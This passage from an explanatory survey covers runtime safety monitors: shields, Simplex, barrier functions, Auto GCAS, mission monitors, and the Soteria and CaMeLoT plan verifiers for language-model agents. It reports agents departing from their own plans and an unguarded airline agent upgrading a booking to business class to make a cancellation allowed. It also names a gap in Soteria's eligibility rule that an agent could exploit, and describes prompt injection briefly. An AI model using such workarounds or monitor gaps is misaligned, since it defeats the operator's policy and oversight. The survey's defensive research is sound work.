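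Bloem and colleagues limit the length of a correction with *k-stabilization*. When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps, counting the current one. After that it must pass on the controller's output unchanged. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. The method assumes that violations are rare. The program finds a suitable k by trying 1, then 2, and so on until a shield exists. For the traffic light, k = 1 was enough, so the shield alters only the faulty step.

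With k = 1, the shield would turn the robot away from the long branch and then let it continue with its own plan. This is better than an arbitrary detour, but it protects unwritten wishes only if the original plan served them. The measure also counts altered steps without regard to their importance, so a correction that changes only the handover in the laboratory counts as short even though the delivery fails.

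### Accepting some risk

The battery calculation assumes that every segment uses exactly 4%. In a real hospital, a segment might almost always use 4% but on rare occasions use 9%. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however small the probability, and this can leave the robot with very few actions. A more practical requirement limits the probability of a violation, for example to 5% per delivery.

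A simple way to enforce such a limit is to test each action's risk separately. Pranger and Könighofer's library calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows the action if this probability is below a threshold. If no action passes, it allows those with the lowest risk. In one of their examples, the threshold is a 5% chance of a violation within the next 15 steps.

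This limits the risk of each choice, but small risks add up. An agent that takes a new 4% risk in each of 15 steps passes the test every time, yet its overall probability of a violation is about 46%. The test doesn't detect this buildup because it calculates the risk of each step as if the agent will act safely afterwards.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that, for limits strictly between 0 and 100%, no shield can guarantee both that every agent stays within the overall limit and that the shield never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which actions have random outcomes.)

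A small example, set here in the hospital, is enough for the proof. A faulty lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can choose a safe action or one that is certain to break a rule. The probability of breaking a rule during the whole trip may be at most 50%.

| Robot | Choice on floor 1 | Choice on floor 2 | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
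| A | Unsafe | Safe | 50% |
| B | Safe | Unsafe | 50% |
| C | Unsafe | Unsafe | 100% |

Robots A and B stay within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must leave both alone. Suppose the lift stops at floor 1 and the robot chooses the unsafe action. The robot could be A or C, which differ only in what they would have done on floor 2. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with A. If it allows the action, it must block the unsafe action on floor 2 to keep C within the limit, which interferes with B.

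A shield has difficulty enforcing a limit on probability because it observes only what happened, and the probability also depends on what might have happened instead. This difficulty disappears when the limit is 0, because no unsafe choice is then acceptable on either floor and the shield doesn't need information about the other floor.

Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields with weaker guarantees. An *optimistic* shield is calculated as if the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that did not occur. It adds up the extra risk along the actual run and restricts the agent to the safest actions once a further choice would exceed the budget. It never interferes with an agent within the limit, but it does not stop robot C. A *pessimistic* shield is calculated as if the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in those situations. It keeps every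 agent within the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

The *saturated* shield lies between the two. It keeps every agent within the limit, and it could not allow any further behavior without losing this guarantee. There are usually many such shields, because the permitted risk can be divided in different ways. In the lift example, one shield could tolerate the unsafe action on floor 1 and another on floor 2. Both are equally good mathematically, though the hospital may care a great deal which floor it is.

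Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield gradually, since they have no algorithm that produces one directly. They start with a classical shield and take choices from a log of earlier runs. For each choice, they calculate the worst an agent could do if the shield allowed it, and they add the choice only if the result stays within the risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up risk that a useful one would need later. The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed after every step, an agent could exceed the limit even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

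The table shows results for simulated delivery drones trained without regard to safety. The limit was 20%. The "simple risk test" blocks any action that increases the risk by more than a fixed amount.

| Shield | Risk, smaller model | Choices allowed, smaller model | Risk, larger model | Choices allowed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
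| Simple risk test | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

In the smaller model, the simple test allowed every choice, and the drone exceeded the limit. In the larger model, the test led to less risk and allowed more freedom than the new shields, but its design didn't guarantee this. The new shields stayed within the limit in both models and allowed three to five times as many choices as the classical shield.

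### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

All these shields need a hand-written model of the environment, which often doesn't exist for a language-model agent in a kitchen or an office. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns one from recorded runs. In the paper's main example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It starts boiling water and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Each action is harmless on its own, but the longer the agent stays away, the closer it comes to breaking the rule.

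ProbGuard describes each moment of a run with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. It counts how often one combination of facts followed another in the recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the run is to stay safe from the current state onwards. If that likelihood falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions so that it can reconsider.

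A shield determines whether a violation can still be avoided, so it would let the agent leave the kitchen as long as there is time to return. ProbGuard instead uses earlier runs to estimate whether an agent like this one will return, so it can warn about an agent that has time to switch off the stove but usually forgets.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

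| Response to a low estimate | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent got little work done. The warning preserved four fifths of the completed tasks and removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs. However, the agent can ignore the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe, so ProbGuard cannot replace a shield where a rule must never be broken.

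The ProbGuard paper also reports tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, ProbGuard gave a warning every time, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That longest warning carries little information, because it came at a threshold of 70%, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 30%, there were no false alarms and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the event.

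The estimates are based on 30 recorded runs per scenario. The researchers calculate that certifying an error margin of ten percentage points would take at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. If an agent is more likely to forget the stove after several interruptions, and no fact in the model records interruptions, the estimate will be wrong.

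### Rules that change during a run

In the work described so far, the rules stay the same throughout a run. In a hospital, a supervisor may close a ward while the robot is on its way, and a shield computed that morning does not account for the closure. *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026) lets operators add and remove hard constraints in a browser during a run. The program converts each constraint into a list of actions forbidden in the current state, and in 95% of trials a change took effect within a millisecond. If the agent gets stuck, a search program takes over under the same constraints. The system reached its goal in the six test setups where this was possible and failed in three with tighter constraints.

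It is so fast partly because it doesn't solve a game. The list covers only actions that violate a constraint now, so by itself it would let the robot take the long branch at the junction. An operator could forbid that branch by hand, but would have to do the battery calculation first.

Corsi and colleagues keep the look-ahead for a robot that moves through unknown terrain, where each obstacle it discovers adds a rule. They calculate one shield per grid cell in advance, which took between 3 and 19 minutes in total, depending on how fine the grid was. During the run, the program combines the shields for the cells that turn out to contain obstacles and allows only the actions that all of them allow. Calculating a new shield after each discovery might take too long for a moving robot, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible because a 20 by 20 grid would need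 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

This intersection can contain dead ends. Suppose at some junction the battery shield allows only corridor A, while the shield for a closed ward allows only corridor B. No action satisfies both, so the robot must not reach that junction. The program therefore removes such states, then repeatedly removes any states that inevitably lead to removed ones, as in the original game. It has far fewer actions to consider, which made the update up to five times faster than a fresh calculation. Updates still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step.

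A new shield is of no use if the robot is already outside its winning region. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle. If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield does. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided that the obstacles don't move. In their tests, the robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck.

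The proof works because a newly discovered obstacle was already there, and the old shield kept the robot away from unseen areas. However, a person who changes a rule can create a violation that no caution could have prevented. If the hospital raises the minimum charge from 10% to 20% while the robot is two segments from the charger with 22%, the robot would need 28% to reach the charger without breaking the new limit. It will arrive with 14%, so a shield can enforce the new limit only if the hospital delays it until after the next charge.

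## Safety envelopes and backup controllers for machines in motion

In the battery example, the robot could turn back at any junction, but a machine in motion has momentum, so a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brakes could stop it in time.

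The safety envelope contains only states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. It is the equivalent of a shield's winning region for continuous motion. Its size depends on the backup controller, so a robot with stronger brakes has a larger envelope.

### Stopping distance

For the hospital robot, the simplest fallback is to brake until it stands still. If it drives at speed v, needs τ seconds before the brakes act and then slows down at a rate b, it needs this much free floor:

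vτ + v²/(2b)

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 1 m/s², the robot covers 0.5 m before the brakes act and 2 m while braking, for a total of 2.5 m. If it proposes a new path that leaves 3 m to the nearest obstacle, the path passes the check. A path that leaves 2.2 m fails, because the robot would still be moving at almost 0.8 m/s when it reached the obstacle. A check that ignored the delay would have let this path through.

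The verdict applies only at this speed. At 1.8 m/s, the robot would need about 2.1 m to stop, so it could slow down first and then take the shorter path. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a visitor walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the visitor covers 2.25 m before the robot stops, so the robot needs 4.75 m of clearance.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which grew out of Sha's work, uses such an envelope to protect a machine from a planner that nobody has verified. It has four parts:

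- the untrusted planner or controller, which does the actual work
- a backup controller that engineers have verified, such as one that brakes to a standstill
- a monitor that determines whether the backup could still keep the machine safe
- a switch that passes on either the planner's command or the backup's

In the basic version, the monitor predicts the state the next command would lead to. If that state is inside the envelope, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup, which can still keep the machine safe because the current state is inside the envelope.

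Since this reasoning doesn't depend on how the planner works, engineers can replace or retrain the planner without verifying the safety mechanism again. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models.

The backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly it in circles in clear airspace. Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth rapidly and wear out the machinery. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until a set condition is met or a person has looked at the problem. Others leave the rest of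 the job to a simpler controller.

Like separate shields, several backups can interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A design with a separate backup for each danger might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. An integrated design could search for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

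### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying a backup controller can be difficult, especially for machines with complicated motion. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require this verification. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines controlled by software.) The backup may be an unverified neural network, because a trusted decision module checks each plan the backup produces.

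The planner proposes a command, and the backup controller adds commands after it to form a sequence that ends in a safe state. The decision module simulates this sequence. If the machine would stay safe during the sequence and indefinitely afterward, the module accepts the sequence, carries out its first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, it carries out the next command from the previously stored sequence.

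Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s with 2.8 m of free floor, and the program decides every 0.25 s. The planner commands the robot to keep going, so the backup generates a sequence of one more step at full speed followed by braking. This needs 2.5 m, so the module accepts it. After the full-speed step, the robot has 2.3 m left. The planner again commands it to keep going, but the new sequence would also need 2.5 m, so the module rejects it. The robot carries out the stored braking commands and stops after 2 m, with 0.3 m to spare.

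Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the planner and the backup produce, provided that it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The module therefore always holds a safe sequence. The machine also stays safe if a calculation takes too long, because the stored sequence is still available.

This guarantee alone would permit a module that rejects everything, so a second theorem states when the planner keeps full control. Each of the planner's commands must leave a safe continuation, the backup must find one whenever it exists, and the module must accept every safe sequence. A poor backup therefore limits what the machine can do without making it less safe.

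In one test, neural networks steered a group of simulated F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the decision module, but with it, 15 crossed in a roundabout-like pattern while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. Both the theorems and the simulated flights require an accurate model of the machine's motion.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch has only two settings, so a robot that comes too close to an obstacle goes from full speed to full braking. *Control barrier functions* allow a gentler correction. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. The machine may then carry out a command u only if

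dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the envelope, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't leave. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, a program picks the one closest to the planner's command u_des:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

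If we leave out the delay, h for the robot can be the free distance d minus the braking distance v²/2. If u is the robot's acceleration and α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≤ h/v − 1. The table shows the result at four distances for a robot moving at 2 m/s whose planner commands it to hold that speed.

| Free distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
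| 6 m | 4 | +1 m/s² | Holds its speed |
| 4 m | 2 | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² | Brakes fully |

A Simplex switch based on the same envelope would not intervene at 3 m. The barrier function gives a smoother ride because it intervenes earlier. With α(h) = 2h, the robot could hold its speed until 3 m and would then have to brake more sharply.

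The method works only if, at every point in the envelope, some available command satisfies the inequality. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding a function that meets this condition is still an open problem for complicated machines with limited brakes and motors. For some machines, there is also no reliable upper limit on how long the minimization takes.

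They also warn that small fluctuations near the edge can turn the correction on and off rapidly, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier functions partly because these functions avoid such jumps. Both could be right, since a correction that varies smoothly with the measured position will still jitter if the measurement jitters.

As with the shields of Corsi and colleagues, the closest safe command need not be the best one in the long run.

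### Computing the envelope in advance or on the spot

A designer can compute the envelope before the machine starts. This makes the check during the run very fast, but the envelope has to hold in all conditions the machine may meet. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.7 m/s², the robot needs almost 3.4 m to stop from 2 m/s. An envelope for all floors therefore rejects the path with 3 m of free space even when the floor is dry. For complicated machines, the available methods make the envelope even more cautious, because they often find only part of the true envelope.

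The alternative is to simulate the fallback during the run, starting from the state the proposed command would lead to. The simulated machine must obey the rules until it reaches one of a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. This approach can use the current floor and load, and it adapts more easily when the surroundings change. But it needs computing power at the moment of decision, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Covering every possible disturbance takes even longer, because the program must calculate a range of future states.

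Black-Box Simplex does all its checking at runtime. If a check finishes late, the machine stays safe but the planner temporarily loses control, so a slow computer leaves the planner in control less of the time.

Jäger and colleagues combine the two approaches. They compute safe regions in advance for different operating conditions and several backup controllers, and a program assembles the envelope for the current conditions during the run. The hospital robot would have separate envelopes for wet and dry floors, and could take the 3 m path on a dry one. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between two commands. The robot does have to know which conditions it is in, because it will use the wrong envelope if it mistakes a wet floor for a dry one.

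### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is a Simplex system in regular service, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery maneuver and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version uses only this maneuver, which makes the recovery easier to verify and familiar to pilots.

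According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, the system has three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger or make the aircraft uncontrollable.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a pilot can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery had to start to avoid annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds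 before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and when a component it depends on has failed. After a recovery, it returns control to the pilot. It does not check whether the aircraft is heading to the right place.

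Shapiro reports that the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither total can be used to calculate a success rate, because both leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, a category that makes up three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

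The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two pilots who had lost consciousness over Nevada came round during the climb and helped to recover the aircraft, though the Center still credits the system with saving their lives. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft.

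The design doesn't transfer directly to an autonomous agent. A fighter pilot is the system's untrusted controller, but the pilot is also trained, and the Air Force trusts the pilot's judgment enough to provide an off switch. In the hospital, the untrusted controller is the robot's planner, and the trained people are the staff. Staff may need a way to override the robot's brakes, but the planner should not have one, because the brakes are there to protect people from its mistakes.

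### Keeping the mission achievable

All the checks so far concern the machine's physical safety. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add a check on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. They describe the mission by the checkpoints the vehicle must pass, its goal, the areas it must not enter and its remaining fuel budget.

Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. At each predicted step, the vehicle must keep a safe distance from other traffic and the edge of the road, and it must still be able to finish the mission within the budget. If any step fails either test, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

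The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with deliberately faulty commands. Some skipped a checkpoint, some led into a forbidden area, and some wasted so much of the budget that the vehicle could no longer finish. The researchers tested each method on the same 108 runs.

| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a forbidden area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
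| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, physical safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Physical safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

Simplex scored zero, as expected, because it had no information about checkpoints or the budget. The monitor in the third row had the mission rules and detected many faults, but usually too late to save the mission. The new monitor completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking further ahead hardly improved on this.

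The result also held for a driving program that had learned by trial and error. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, the program completed 28% of missions on its own, 25% with a check on physical safety and 75% with the mission check. In runs without faults, the monitor, when predicting four steps ahead, rejected 8% of the commands that would have kept the mission achievable.

The fallback was the weak point. It had stepped in during all 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, and in 24 of them the vehicle also broke a physical safety limit. Their monitor predicts where the planner's command leads but, unlike Black-Box Simplex, doesn't verify that the fallback could take over safely from there. A stricter version would accept a command only if it had already found a safe way to complete the rest of the mission.

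For the hospital robot, a mission check could reject an obstacle-free detour that is too long to reach the laboratory by 10:00. It would also catch a robot that drives safely back to its charging dock with the sample still in the box, as long as the laboratory is on its list of checkpoints. But the monitor takes the checkpoints, the goal and the budget as given. If the laboratory has closed and a nurse on the ward now needs the sample back, the monitor will reject the return trip and keep the robot heading to the closed laboratory.

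## Verifying a plan in advance and handling steps that depart from it

Because a written plan has an end, a program can check before the robot moves whether the plan includes signing the log after a handover. If the plan leads from the handover straight back to the charging dock, the program can reject it. A monitor cannot establish during a run that the robot will never sign the log, because the robot could still sign it later.

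Checking the whole plan also exposes dead ends. Suppose the robot's revised plan is to take the lift if it is working and the ramp if it is free, with no instruction for when neither is available. Every step is harmless, and a shield would keep the robot safe in front of the broken lift. But the robot would have no next step and would not deliver the sample.

To get these advantages, somebody has to write the plan in a form that a program can analyze, and the agent has to follow it. But Oota and colleagues found that language-model agents often don't follow plans they have written themselves.

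### A plan as a graph of guarded steps

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, requires a language model to write its plan in a small programming language. The plan forms a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each transition between stages performs at most one action, usually a tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for the agent to take that transition. The graph ends in accepting states, where the task is finished, and halting states, where the agent must stop, for instance because the policy forbids the request.

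The verifier also needs two kinds of rules. A *tool contract* states what must be true of a tool's inputs (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees about its output (the postcondition). A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A *policy specification* restricts the order of calls and the data that pass between them. One airline rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the policy document, and people check them clause by clause.

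In the paper's main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Two of the airline's rules matter here. The agent must first verify that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. The language model proposes this plan:

| Stage | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Apply rule |
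| Apply rule | None | Cancel, if 24 hours or less; otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | End (accepting) |
| Not permitted | None | End (halting) |

The plan applies the 24-hour rule correctly, but it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

### The three proofs

The verifier works through the graph and builds a formula Σ(s) for each stage s, describing everything that must be true when the agent gets there. Each tool call adds its postcondition, and each guard adds its condition. At the stage "Cancel", for example, Σ includes the condition that the booking is at most 24 hours old. Where two paths meet, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three things.

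**Preconditions.** Every call must have valid inputs. If the plan calls tool a with inputs v under guard g, Dafny has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

where P is the precondition of a.

**Progress.** The agent must never get stuck. Every stage before the end must be reachable, and at least one of its guards must hold when the agent arrives:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The stage "Apply rule" passes because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the plan had covered only "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have had no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the proof would have failed. The plan with the lift and the ramp fails in the same way.

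**Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every rule. For this proof, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path with their order, inputs and results. It also records which tools' results went into each variable. The rule about flown trips reads:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger had not flown. At the end of the path through "Cancel", the log contains a cancellation but no such check. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria sends the language model the rule that the plan breaks.

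The repaired plan needs the missing call and, because the rule requires the call's result to be "true", a branch for passengers who have already flown. That branch must not lead to the cancellation.

The language model gets a limited number of attempts, eight in the main tests. If none succeeds, Soteria continues with the plan for which it could prove the most and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

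Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria stores standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds as *sub-plans* that it has already verified. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier then uses only the sub-plan's contract. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 stages to 8. Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

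The proofs assume that the tools behave as their contracts state, and they require a plan without loops. When a step needs judgment, such as choosing a suitable flight, the plan can call a language model and attach a condition to its answer, for example that the flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes that the answer will meet this condition, and Soteria checks whether it does during the run.

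### When the agent departs from the plan

The language model that carries out the verified plan may depart from it. In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at the current stage. In the guided mode, the agent sees the rest of the plan as a flowchart but may call any tool. A monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the resulting trace would break a contract or a rule.

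Suppose the customer wants to cancel one reservation and also asks about another. Just before cancelling, the agent tries to look up the other reservation. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan has no such step. Guided mode allows it because looking something up doesn't break any rules.

Guided mode therefore accepts any deviation that breaks no rule, which suits an agent that has to react to a customer. It protects later duties less well, because the proof that the agent will perform them covers only the plan. Once the agent leaves the plan, the monitor checks for outstanding duties only at the end of the task.

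Soteria aborts the run if a tool returns something the tool's contract rules out. The proofs relied on that contract, so their guarantee no longer covers the rest of the plan.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested guided mode on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in which a language model plays the customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use many tools. They compared Soteria with four other methods: no guard, AgentSpec, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and a monitor for conditions on the agent's behavior (Agent Behavioral Contracts). The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. The second number in each cell is for the best of the other four methods.

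| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

With Soteria, conformance was 100% for every model and benchmark, so no run broke a rule. With the other methods, it ranged from 41.9% to 93.0%. As with Agent-C, the perfect score follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules used for scoring. The researchers also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score therefore confirms that the monitor works, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

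In one of the paper's examples, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, since the policy allows business-class cancellations. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria would have stopped this run because the agent skipped the check for flown trips. However, Soteria's eligibility rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation and then looking it up again.

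Much of the gain in success seems to come from guidance. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and it transferred 23 customers to a human. In one of these tasks, it gathered everything it needed for an exchange in 11 calls and then gave up. With a plan that named the next step, it made the change every time. The comparison favors Soteria because its library of checked procedures spells out what the other methods received only as policy text.

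Soteria's rules reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed from 30.2% to 18.6%. With no guard, however, it completed only 11.6% of tasks without a violation. Most violations were writing a file without looking at the folder first or reading the result back afterwards. A user who doesn't care about these precautions would complete more tasks without Soteria.

Most of these figures come from a single attempt per task. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, using three planning attempts instead of eight to save money. Across the five runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

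Planning can raise or lower the cost of a task. Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message in an airline task, which raised the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 to $0.80, from $0.32 without a guard. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, which reduced wasted steps and cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

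| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With plan verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan made little difference by itself. With verification and sub-plans but no monitor, a fifth of the runs with GPT-5.4-mini and two fifths of those with Gemini 3 Flash still broke a rule. The likely reason is that the agents departed from their plans, since nearly all plans with sub-plans passed verification, at least for GPT-5.4-mini.

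The monitor closed this gap, and success rose along with conformance. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, more than a third of those completions broke a rule.

The experiment does not show how well the monitor would do without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which the researchers gave translated versions of the same rules. It reached 50% success with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the plan probably helps agents recover after a block. But the comparison is imperfect because AgentSpec also missed some violations.

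### Checking plans written as program code

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) verifies plans that a language model writes in a restricted form of Python. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defense against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan from trusted instructions, and another, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source, and its rules can keep untrusted data out of sensitive tool calls. It checks these rules at each call during the run.

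CaMeLoT turns the code into a finite graph before the first call. A model checker, a program that searches such a graph exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. The rules use a branching version of temporal logic with two additional symbols, A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". For an agent that handles security alerts, one rule is:

AG (create_ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

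Whenever the agent opens a ticket, every path the plan can then take must eventually resolve the ticket or pass it on. If a path leaves the ticket open, the model checker returns that path, and the language model uses the path to repair the plan.

The symbol E is useful for conditional requests. A bank customer asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if something seems suspicious. Requiring a new password on every path would be wrong. CaMeLoT requires only that the change remains possible after the agent has looked:

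AG (get_transactions → EF update_password)

The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling a security alert. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this gap was expected. A comparison on CaMeL's own 28 rules is more informative. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of them in advance, while the other six depended on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

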